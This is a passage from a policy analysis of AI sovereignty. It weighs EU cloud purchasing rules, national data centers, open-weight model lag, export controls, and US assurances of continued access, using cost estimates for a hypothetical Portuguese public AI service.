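The Commission argues that contracts and technical controls can't override a law that binds the cloud company. It says the sovereign versions of cloud services now on sale don't solve the main problems, which are the reach of foreign law and possible disruption. It adds that the GDPR led companies to tighten contracts but didn't make Europe less dependent on those companies. Three non-European companies hold more than 70 percent of the European cloud market, while European companies' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed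 there.

Chavez, who has held public policy jobs at Google and Microsoft, agrees that American law overrides contracts. But he doubts that ownership rules solve much, because a European-owned service may still depend on American chips, software, models and updates. He fears that Europe will spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return, and he would rather have Washington limit its own powers.

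He is right about the inputs, as the lack of any rule on chips confirms. But he gives too little weight to time. An American-run assistant can stop in an evening, whereas one that a European company runs with American software can keep working for months while the office looks for a replacement, which would greatly reduce the damage.

Ownership rules also do more to protect data than to prevent cutoffs. Chavez himself writes that American legal process can reach data if an American company can access it. A European company with no American business largely avoids that risk, and the act would require a European company with a foreign subsidiary to prevent the subsidiary from accessing its European customers' data.

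Many European firms object to the cost of AI sovereignty and to losing the best technology. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* names Volvo and Stellantis among the worried firms, and quotes the German software company SAP as saying that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". SAP has a stake in the outcome because one of its subsidiaries runs Microsoft's cloud software for the German public sector. Other firms spread their risk, such as Siemens, which uses American, European and Chinese models. This protects Siemens against losing any one of them, but not against an order that covers every American provider.

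The act directly binds only public buyers for now, which is why Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, told Raconteur that these fears may be overstated. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains that companies in critical sectors could carry out the same risk assessments voluntarily, and that the Commission could later require some of them to do so. The Commission also expects regulated industries to copy public buyers.

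The Commission's own estimates put a price on the change for public bodies. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* gives these five-year costs of moving to sovereign services:

| Public body | Cost over five years | Per year, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized municipality | €4.7–6 million | €1 million |
| National agency | €7.3–8.6 million | €1.6 million |
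| Ministry | €16.6–18.6 million | €3.5 million |

The municipality's figure is based on moving about 30 percent of its systems. The Commission says the cost of moving existing systems is difficult to estimate. A weaker AI model could also take up more staff time, which doesn't appear on a cloud bill.

Supporters answer that public demand would let European cloud companies grow, improve and eventually compete on price. The Commission wants to double their market share to 30 percent. The act's other purchasing rule would contribute less to that goal. It would require public bodies buying innovative cloud or AI services to give some credit for European technology, including chips, but the Commission suggests capping that credit at 15 points out of 120.

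### When the rules could take effect

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both still have to approve the proposed act. Hogan Lovells calls the four levels the act's most contested part. In *Cloud AI Development Act*, Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, welcomes the proposal but wants the levels to depend on how sensitive each use is and to stay open to trusted foreign partners.

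Pinsent Masons says that complex digital laws usually take one to three years to pass. On that timeline, the act would be adopted between mid-2027 and mid-2029. Its rules would apply a year after it entered into force, and public bodies that had to change suppliers would then have up to 12 months to do so. Portugal's social security office might therefore not have to replace its assistant until sometime between 2029 and 2031.

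## National data centers and open-weight models

Portugal's social security office can move its AI assistant to a European company only if that company has the chips to run a model and the right to use one. Governments are spending heavily on chips but mostly using models that others developed. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, listed 184 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China in June 2026. It listed 139 at its launch in April, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a Consensus Drift post by Chavez, who co-wrote the index. About 59 percent of the 184 projects build infrastructure such as data centers, and 32 percent build models.

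### Four ways to host AI at home

Each option in the table removes more foreign control than the one above it. The cost in the second row comes from the worked example later in this section.

| Option | What a foreign government can still do | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company's data center on home soil | Order the company to hand over data or stop the service | Little public money, unless the state reserves capacity |
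| A domestic company running a licensed foreign model on foreign chips | Stop new versions and new chips, or have the license withdrawn | About $100 million a year for a million office workers |
| A domestic company running an open-weight model on foreign chips | Stop new chips and the release of newer models | The same, plus engineers to adapt the model |
| A frontier model trained at home on foreign chips | Stop new chips | Probably billions of dollars for each generation |

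Abu Dhabi chose a version of the first option. Its government has budgeted $3.54 billion for a cloud with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the American company Oracle runs inside the emirate. That is almost $900,000 per chip, so the budget must also cover a lot of software and services. The data stays in Abu Dhabi, but the US government can still give Oracle orders.

The second and third options remove the foreign operator but still rely on foreign chips. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the index. CNAS concludes that a country that builds data centers to escape American clouds still depends on American technology, but at a different layer. However, a chip embargo takes effect far more slowly than an order to a cloud company.

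A country that picks an open-weight model gets it for free but usually builds on foreign work. Of the 25 model projects in the index that disclose their base model, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta. Chinese models were rare before 2025 and now appear in six countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have used Alibaba's Qwen.

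About 40 percent of the model projects train from scratch, and all of those models lag far behind the frontier. South Korea's A.X K1, from a group led by SK Telecom, took 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips about 73 days to train. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, the computing would cost only $5 million to $8 million, not counting salaries, data and failed experiments. But Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. At that rate, a government that could just afford a $1 billion model today would need $4 billion to $12 billion to keep up two years later.

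A weaker model can still be worth having. A Swiss public consortium trained the model Apertus from scratch. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and it did this better than one of Meta's models. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) concludes from the experiences of India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they needn't depend on the United States or China either.

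### What is running, and for whom

Spending totals are a poor guide to what governments have delivered. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment CNAS found, but its figures mix early announcements, signed contracts and money already spent. Machines that researchers or officials can use today are better evidence. The table combines entries from the CNAS index, the Indian figure from *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026), and two large public machines that opened in Germany and Britain in 2025.

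| System | AI chips | Status | Operator | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | 34,381 | Running | 14 cloud companies | Indian developers and researchers |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000, Nvidia | Running | Jülich research center | Scientists |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448, Nvidia | Running | University of Bristol | Researchers |
| Abu Dhabi sovereign cloud | More than 4,000, Nvidia | Running | Oracle | Government and regulated industries |
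| Helios, Poland | 464, Nvidia | Running | AGH University, Kraków | Researchers |
| Adastra2, France | 112, AMD | Running | CINES, a national computing center | Academic and industrial researchers |
| 1HealthAI, Spain | Not specified | In development | Galicia's supercomputing center | Health companies and researchers |
| African Compute Initiative | Not specified | In development | University of Cape Town | About 100 people in its first year |

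The European machines in the table mostly serve scientists. Researchers can train models on them, as Polish researchers have done on Helios, but the machines weren't designed to answer a million office workers' daily questions. If American providers withdrew, a government could take over some of these machines for essential services, but that would leave less computing time for the research they were built for.

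Spain's 1HealthAI, which has a budget of $97.1 million, is one of the EU's "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with free help for companies. In 2025 the EU also announced plans for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The biggest plan is Stargate UAE, a campus meant to reach 5 gigawatts with 2.5 million Nvidia chips. The consortium behind it includes OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The campus would put a great deal of computing in the UAE, but much of it would be under American control.

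Infrastructure made up 80 percent of the 41 projects that governments launched in the first half of 2026, up from 62 percent in the previous six months. CNAS names India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan among the few countries with working programs for computing, models and data together. Forty percent of the countries in the index have only one project.

### Sizing a service for a million office workers

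Suppose Portugal wanted a domestic AI service for a million office workers, each of whom has the model process 300,000 tokens a day, roughly ten documents as long as the accountant's lease. The chips are busy eight hours a day, as in the earlier example of a cluster that serves only Portuguese offices.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 1 million users × 300,000 | 300 billion |
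| Tokens per chip per day | 2,000 a second × 8 hours | 57.6 million |
| Chips | 300 billion ÷ 57.6 million | About 5,200 |
| Power | 5,200 × 1.275 kW × 1.41 | 9.3 MW |
| Servers and networking | 5,200 × $50,000, spread over 4 years | $65 million a year |
| Electricity | 9.3 MW all year at $0.12 per kWh | $10 million a year |
| Building | 9.3 MW × $9.6 million, spread over 15 years | $6 million a year |
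| Staff, repairs and software | Assumed | $15 million a year |
| **Total** | | **$96 million a year** |

That is $96 per user per year, or about $1.30 per million tokens over 250 working days.

The power and building cost figures come from Syed and colleagues. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, and the average data center uses another 41 percent for cooling and other overhead. The building cost is based on a $300 million American investment that added 31.3 megawatts of data center capacity in Africa.

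The other inputs are illustrative, and the speed of the chips is the least certain. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that each of its chips could read about 9,200 tokens a second, including text already in its cache, or write about 1,850. The same chips would process fewer tokens per second with a larger model or a less experienced operator. The estimate also includes no spare capacity for the busiest hour of the day.

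The size of the service depends less on the number of users than on what they do. If workers hand over whole tasks to AI agents, which read and write far more than a chatbot does, use per person could easily grow tenfold. The service would then need 52,000 chips, 93 megawatts and close to $1 billion a year. Even without that growth, the Portuguese service would need about eleven times as many chips as Helios has, yet it would process less than 1 percent as many tokens as Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models. Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

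Memory is the part most likely to push the service over budget. Woodward and Rogoyski describe shortages of AI chips and the memory chips they use. According to a December 2026 report in Android Authority, the market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the world's memory capacity. If the shortage raised server prices by 30 percent, the service would cost about $116 million a year instead of $96 million. Delay could be a bigger problem than price, because the largest buyers have already reserved their supply and a government that ordered after a cutoff began would be among the last to receive servers.

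Memory also sets a minimum size for the service. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, so holding one copy takes ten chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each. Processing text requires additional memory. A town hall that wants to run AI on its own premises will need a much smaller model.

In the earlier estimate for an economy the size of Portugal's, a 30-day cutoff cost about 0.7 billion euros and a 180-day cutoff 4.4 billion. If a domestic service costing $96 million a year prevented the whole loss, it would pay for itself with one 30-day cutoff about every seven years, or one 180-day cutoff about every 45 years, even if nobody used it between cutoffs. These loss estimates use invented inputs, and a real service would prevent only part of the loss because firms would still need time to switch. But people would presumably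 use the service in normal times too, which would save some of the money they now spend abroad.

### How far open models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, he takes its score on an index that combines many tests, then finds the first day when a closed model with at least that score was on public sale.

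| Model | Score | Days behind on December 3, 2026 | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, closed) | 368 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 337 | 93 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 323 | 177 | 175 |

The gap has not obviously narrowed. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind this summer. Raschka gives no figure for the main European candidate, Large 4, from the French company Mistral. The Next Web reports that the model has a trillion parameters and that Mistral released its weights in late October.

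Other methods give a somewhat longer lag for open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and cites Epoch AI's average of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests by the British and American government AI institutes that illustrate how far Kimi K3 lags behind closed models in cybersecurity. The institutes asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. The best closed models gained full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The institutes also used a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to get through. Kimi K3 reached the end in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for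 the strongest closed models. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't get that performance from them.

The Lisbon accountant would hardly notice a three-month lag, since her lease questions would go to a model about as good as the best one on sale in early September. The lag is a greater concern for a power company defending its network against attackers who have the newest models.

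All of these comparisons leave out models that the labs have not released, so open models are further behind the frontier than the comparisons show. If Anthropic and other labs keep their best models off the market for safety reasons, open models could catch up with what customers can buy while falling further behind the best models that exist.

### Will the supply of open weights last?

Open models gained an obvious selling point in June. According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the US government's order against Anthropic, under a license that lets anyone download and run it. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Qwen. But new open models will keep appearing only as long as their makers want to publish them and their governments allow it.

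In July China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their most advanced models, with options up to barring public release, according to The Wire China (2026). On October 16 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology. The draft would simplify licenses for open-source exports and exclude technology that is already public. The ministry took comments until November 15.

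The draft also exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which Beijing can switch off later. It would require licenses for the kind of access Beijing can't switch off. This arrangement is the opposite of what a user country would want.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open models. There are good reasons to expect only a partial shift. Cheung and Wang explain that open weights help China make up for its shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* adds that Beijing allowed the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 when it could have stopped them. Most likely, good open models will keep appearing, but the very best will come out late or not at all.

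Washington could also cut off the supply of Chinese open models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought in July that the administration was certain to put some Chinese AI companies on its export blacklist. Officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, replied that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban and did not consider bans useful. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

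Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could enforce a ban. A government can forbid its companies to publish, host or use a model, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. A ban that applied to American companies could still affect users in Portugal. If the accountant's software supplier ran Kimi on Amazon's machines in Frankfurt, Amazon might have to stop hosting it, and the supplier would need a European host with spare chips.

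If Chinese developers alone stopped releasing open models, a country could fall back on Amazon's Ergo, which is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If all developers stopped today, the best open model would be about fifteen months behind the frontier a year from now. It would also have no information about tax rules adopted after its training, so the accountant's software would have to include the new rules with each question.

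Free model weights can create a different dependence. A Lawfare essay compares them with the subsidized equipment that Chinese companies used to build telephone networks in poorer countries. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its network. The comparison fits best where a Chinese company also supplies the chips, the cloud and the engineers. It is weak for a local firm that runs a downloaded model on Nvidia hardware, since the firm can switch to another company's model in days or weeks.

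### The case against building at home

If all 27 EU countries built a service like the Portuguese one, each would need its own reserve of chips, engineers and copy of the same models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that neighboring countries pool capacity. A shared cluster is cheaper and easier to keep busy, but the countries that don't host it would still depend on a foreign government, though a friendlier one.

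**Idle chips.** The example assumes that the chips are busy eight hours a day. Sharing them across Europe would add only a few busy hours, because European offices open within a few hours of each other. Work that can wait until night would add more. Tax offices could check returns, hospitals could code their records, and researchers could train models. If night work doubled the busy hours to sixteen, the cost per token would fall by about half. But a government that builds a data center before finding users may not have enough useful work to fill those hours.

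**Energy and water.** Syed and colleagues model a cluster of 1,024 chips. In the UAE, with evaporative cooling, it would use up to 34.3 million liters of water a year, as much as 940 people need. Immersing the chips in liquid coolant would cut that by 98 percent, so water use depends mainly on what the builder is willing to pay for. Carbon emissions are harder to avoid. The same cluster would emit 14,330 tons of carbon dioxide a year on Bangladesh's grid and 412 tons on Sweden's. On emissions alone, Bangladesh would do better to rent computing from Scandinavia. They describe their figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, but a 35-fold difference is large enough to remain even if the figures are considerably off. They advise countries short of water or power to run small models instead of training large ones, which would also cost less.

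A national data center is a fixed target for physical attack. Ukraine began moving government data to cloud services abroad around the time of Russia's invasion in 2022. Microsoft, which was helping with the move, reported that one of the first Russian cruise missile strikes hit a government data center. A country that fears its neighbor's missiles more than US export controls is safer with its computing abroad. Most countries can reduce the danger by splitting the chips between two or three sites, so that one strike leaves at least half the service running. The model is easy to protect because a copy fits on a few hard drives, which a government can keep at an embassy.

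## Agreements that promise continued access

A country that runs its own AI service still has to buy chips and the best models from abroad, so it may also want a promise of continued supply, which for most countries would have to come from the United States. Chavez proposed terms for such a promise in July 2026, a few weeks after the order against Anthropic, and Woodward and Rogoyski make similar recommendations.

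### What a user country could ask for

Chavez would let Washington cut off an ally or trusted partner only for a short list of reasons. These are evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, prohibited military or intelligence use, a serious security breach, stealing a model's parameters, or something similarly damaging. He would also limit how it does so:

- The government gives the partner notice and a chance to fix the problem, except in a narrowly defined emergency.
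- It names the legal authority it is using, so that nobody can pass off its order as the provider's own decision.
- It tries milder steps first, such as slowing the service or supervising a handover.
- AI that hospitals and other essential public services rely on keeps running even during a full cutoff.
- If the order concerns a whole model, it restricts particular uses or users where possible, not every foreigner.

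In return, the partner would have to keep security commitments of its own. Woodward and Rogoyski would add published criteria, consultation before any restriction, and remedies, much like the assurances governments seek for energy and defense supplies.

Advance notice of a cutoff would probably be the most valuable promise. In the earlier estimate for an economy the size of Portugal's, a cutoff cost 4.4 billion euros if firms needed 180 days to switch. With 60 days' notice, only 120 of those days would fall after the cutoff, and the loss would drop to about 3 billion euros. If firms could switch in 30 days, the same notice would eliminate the loss.

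The US government has allowed such transitions before. It licensed sales that kept existing Huawei networks running from May 2019 until August 2020. In 2024 it let the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky keep updating its American customers' software for about three months after announcing a ban. Chavez points out that the government allowed both at its discretion, not under a rule.

A notice period can also work as a threat. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for the Swiss bank MBaer. The day after the proposal, MBaer gave up its appeal against losing its Swiss license and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalized the measure.

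The list of permitted reasons would constrain the US government less. In June, officials could probably have called the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards a serious security breach and used the emergency track, though they would have had to justify shutting out every foreigner.

For the hospital exception to work, the user country would have to give providers a list of essential accounts in advance and keep it up to date. In June, Anthropic would have had as much trouble identifying hospitals as identifying foreigners, especially hospitals that use the model through another company's software.

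### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

The most developed assurance so far covers chips. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes the planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi, Emirati investment in the United States and a joint working group, but contains nothing about cutoffs.

The UAE's obligations are more specific. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the UAE's ambassador in Washington lists regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the UAE accepted limits on cooperation with China.

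After the working group met in March 2026, the State Department reaffirmed "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The National (2026) reported that the agreements on chips remained "ironclad" and that the UAE stood by its promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The first chips arrived around the beginning of May, a year after the deal.

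In July the Commerce Department turned part of this into a regulation, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It decides who in the UAE can receive advanced AI chips without a license:

| Recipient | License-free chips | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, but not state-owned companies | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
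| The Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42 | Yes | April 6, 2027, unless the department acts |
| Other companies | Only after approval | – |

G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their approval if they have not become American companies by the end date. American firms operating in the UAE therefore hold much of the secure access.

A published regulation is still worth more than a promise in a press statement, but the department issued this one without asking for public comment, as export law allows, and could withdraw it the same way. Separate controls on military and other sensitive uses also remain in force.

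The assurance did not cover access to models. When the June order took Fable 5 off the market, Emirati customers lost it along with everyone else. But chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running if Washington changed its policy.

The UAE at least talks as if it trusts the arrangement. Al Otaiba said in May that his country was "not hedging", according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). But one of the UAE's government-backed model projects has used Alibaba's Qwen.

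### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration also promotes American AI to foreign buyers in general through the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer packages that include chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counted 78 applications. In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups, one of which includes Salesforce, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

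The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) offers sellers government advocacy, priority review of export licenses and help with finding finance. It does not guarantee them a license, and it lists no promise to buyers that the service will continue.

The conditions also limit a buyer's fallback options. Companies from "countries of concern", which include China, can't take part even as local installers, and a package can't contain their open-weight models. If Portugal's social security office bought a package and wanted a Chinese model as a backup, it would have to obtain it separately.

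Chavez would use the program as a pilot. Washington would write limits on its own powers into a few deals, and the providers would commit to customer-held encryption keys, continuity plans and ways for customers to leave. He hopes the European Commission would then accept such services at the middle levels of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. If the Commission still refused, he argues, the levels would be industrial policy rather than a measure of sovereignty.

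American sanctions and export-control laws stay in force even when a deal promises continued access. One test in the proposed act is whether a country has laws that could force a company to disrupt its service, so the Commission could refuse on that ground without favoring European companies.

### The G7 and the Manchester Compact

At the G7 summit in June, Lutnick raised an access scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to a source cited in The Jerusalem Post (2026). European governments had a particular interest because no European bank had yet received Mythos (Rose, Rinke and colleagues, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*). European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that safe access served both sides because their financial systems are connected (quoted in The National).

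The summit ended without an access scheme. The leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how advanced models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. When Fable 5 returned two weeks later, allies still had no right to use it.

On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The announced subjects do not include continued access, though negotiators could perhaps raise it under beneficial use. The G20 would be a useful place to do so because both the United States and China belong to it, but either could block the idea.

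### Data embassies

A data embassy protects a state's data from the government of the country where the data is stored. The host country agrees that its officials may not access or search the other state's computers without permission. Estonia set up the first one, in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement and keeps copies of its most important state registers there, in case an attack disables its systems at home. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in April 2025 would let foreign states and some companies run data centers there under foreign law.

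The idea suits AI that a country runs itself. Portugal could put its own chips and an open-weight model in Sweden, and Swedish officials would have no right to seize the machines or read the prompts. It would not help the Lisbon accountant, because an American order binds her provider wherever its computers are.

### GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation is the longest test of whether allies believe American assurances. The US military used to degrade the civilian GPS signal on purpose, which could put positions off by up to 100 meters. In 1997, Congress required the Defense Department to provide the civilian service continuously and worldwide without user fees. President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation in May 2000. In September 2007, the government announced that its next generation of satellites would be unable to degrade the signal this way.

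Europe built its own system, Galileo, anyway. EU transport ministers approved its development in March 2002. Private financing collapsed in 2007, and that November, two months after the American announcement, EU governments agreed to spend 3.4 billion euros of public money on the project. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even friendly states duplicate a service that one state controls, because assurances are never fully credible. They estimate that Galileo and its Russian and Chinese counterparts together cost tens of billions of dollars.

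Besides acting out of distrust, European governments wanted a European space industry, and by 2007 they had years of work to protect. The American assurance was also incomplete, since the United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis. Chavez takes the case as a reason to offer assurances early, before allies have committed money to alternatives. The United States has not resumed deliberately degrading GPS since 2000, so it seems that even a promise kept for a long time may not stop allies from building a substitute.

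A promise of continued access to AI would be harder to believe than one about GPS, because an AI provider can block one country's customers, while a GPS satellite sends the same signal to everyone below it. The 2007 commitment also changed the hardware, and no president can add the missing equipment to a satellite in orbit. The closest equivalent for AI is a copy of the model running on the user country's own computers.

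### Limits on American use of SWIFT data

The EU has negotiated limits on American access to data. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury secretly obtained records from SWIFT, the bank-messaging network, which kept copies in a data center in Virginia. *The New York Times* disclosed the program in 2006. At the end of 2009, SWIFT stopped keeping US copies of messages between European banks, so the Treasury needed European cooperation to keep getting them.

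The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010, and a version with stricter terms took effect that August. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request, and overseers appointed by the EU can block searches inside the Treasury.

Washington accepted these limits when it wanted data it could no longer easily take on its own. Distrust persisted after the agreement. In October 2013, after leaked documents suggested that American intelligence had tapped SWIFT directly, the European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension, but the Commission kept it in force. The agreement limits only the use of data and leaves Washington's power to cut banks off unchanged.

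### Permanent powers and temporary promises

According to Chavez, the central difficulty is that the American government's power to cut off a service is permanent, while its restraint is temporary. The power comes from sanctions and export-control statutes, which only Congress can repeal, but most promises not to use it are made in executive orders, regulations or public statements, which a president can withdraw.

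The US government has changed terms of access quickly. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave 18 close allies preferential access to chips, four months after it was issued. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced license requirements for AI chip sales to five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The department used an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency considers public comments.

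Several things could make a promise costlier to break:

- **Publicity.** Chavez argues that after calling its promise to the UAE "ironclad", Washington would pay a price for reversing it without a good reason. Other buyers would notice.
- **Money.** A contract could require compensation after a government cutoff, but a refund of fees wouldn't be enough. In the earlier example, the country spent 10 billion a year on AI and lost output at a rate of 30 billion a year during a cutoff, so a refund would cover only a third of the loss. Providers would charge for promising more.
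- **Legislation.** Congress could make an order against an ally lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with published reasons. It could also let foreign customers challenge orders in court. It would probably keep an emergency exception, and officials would be tempted to use it often.
- **Possession.** A provider could place a copy of its model in the user country under an export license granted in advance. Washington could then stop updates but couldn't switch the copy off remotely. Providers and American officials would worry about theft, so they are least likely to allow this for the newest models.

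### Pooling capacity among user countries

User countries can also make promises to one another. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with nearly 12,000 AMD chips, serves a group of about ten countries that share its cost and computing time. Woodward and Rogoyski, who recommend such pooling, also point to a UAE-financed supercomputer in India that runs on American chips.

Suppose five countries of Portugal's size each want a reserve AI service for a million office workers, at the $96 million a year estimated earlier. If they share one reserve of that size, each pays about $19 million. The shared reserve is enough if Washington cuts off only one of them in a tax dispute. If it cuts off all foreign users, all five need the reserve at once and each gets a fifth of the capacity it planned for. Preparing for that would take five times as many chips, so sharing would save money mainly on staff and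 buildings. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise regularly rehearsing the switch to a reserve, which a pool would have to do with all its members at once.

The host might also keep the computing capacity for itself in an emergency. A data-embassy agreement could give each member legal control of its own machines, but the host would still control the power supply.

Countries can also get better terms by bargaining together. In the earlier example, an economy the size of the EU's could hurt the sender far more than a small one could, and the SWIFT agreement shows that the EU can win limits when it controls something the United States wants. Portugal would therefore probably get a better assurance through the EU than by itself. In return, the United States might require security conditions like those the UAE accepted, including limits on Chinese technology, and EU governments would have trouble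 agreeing on those.
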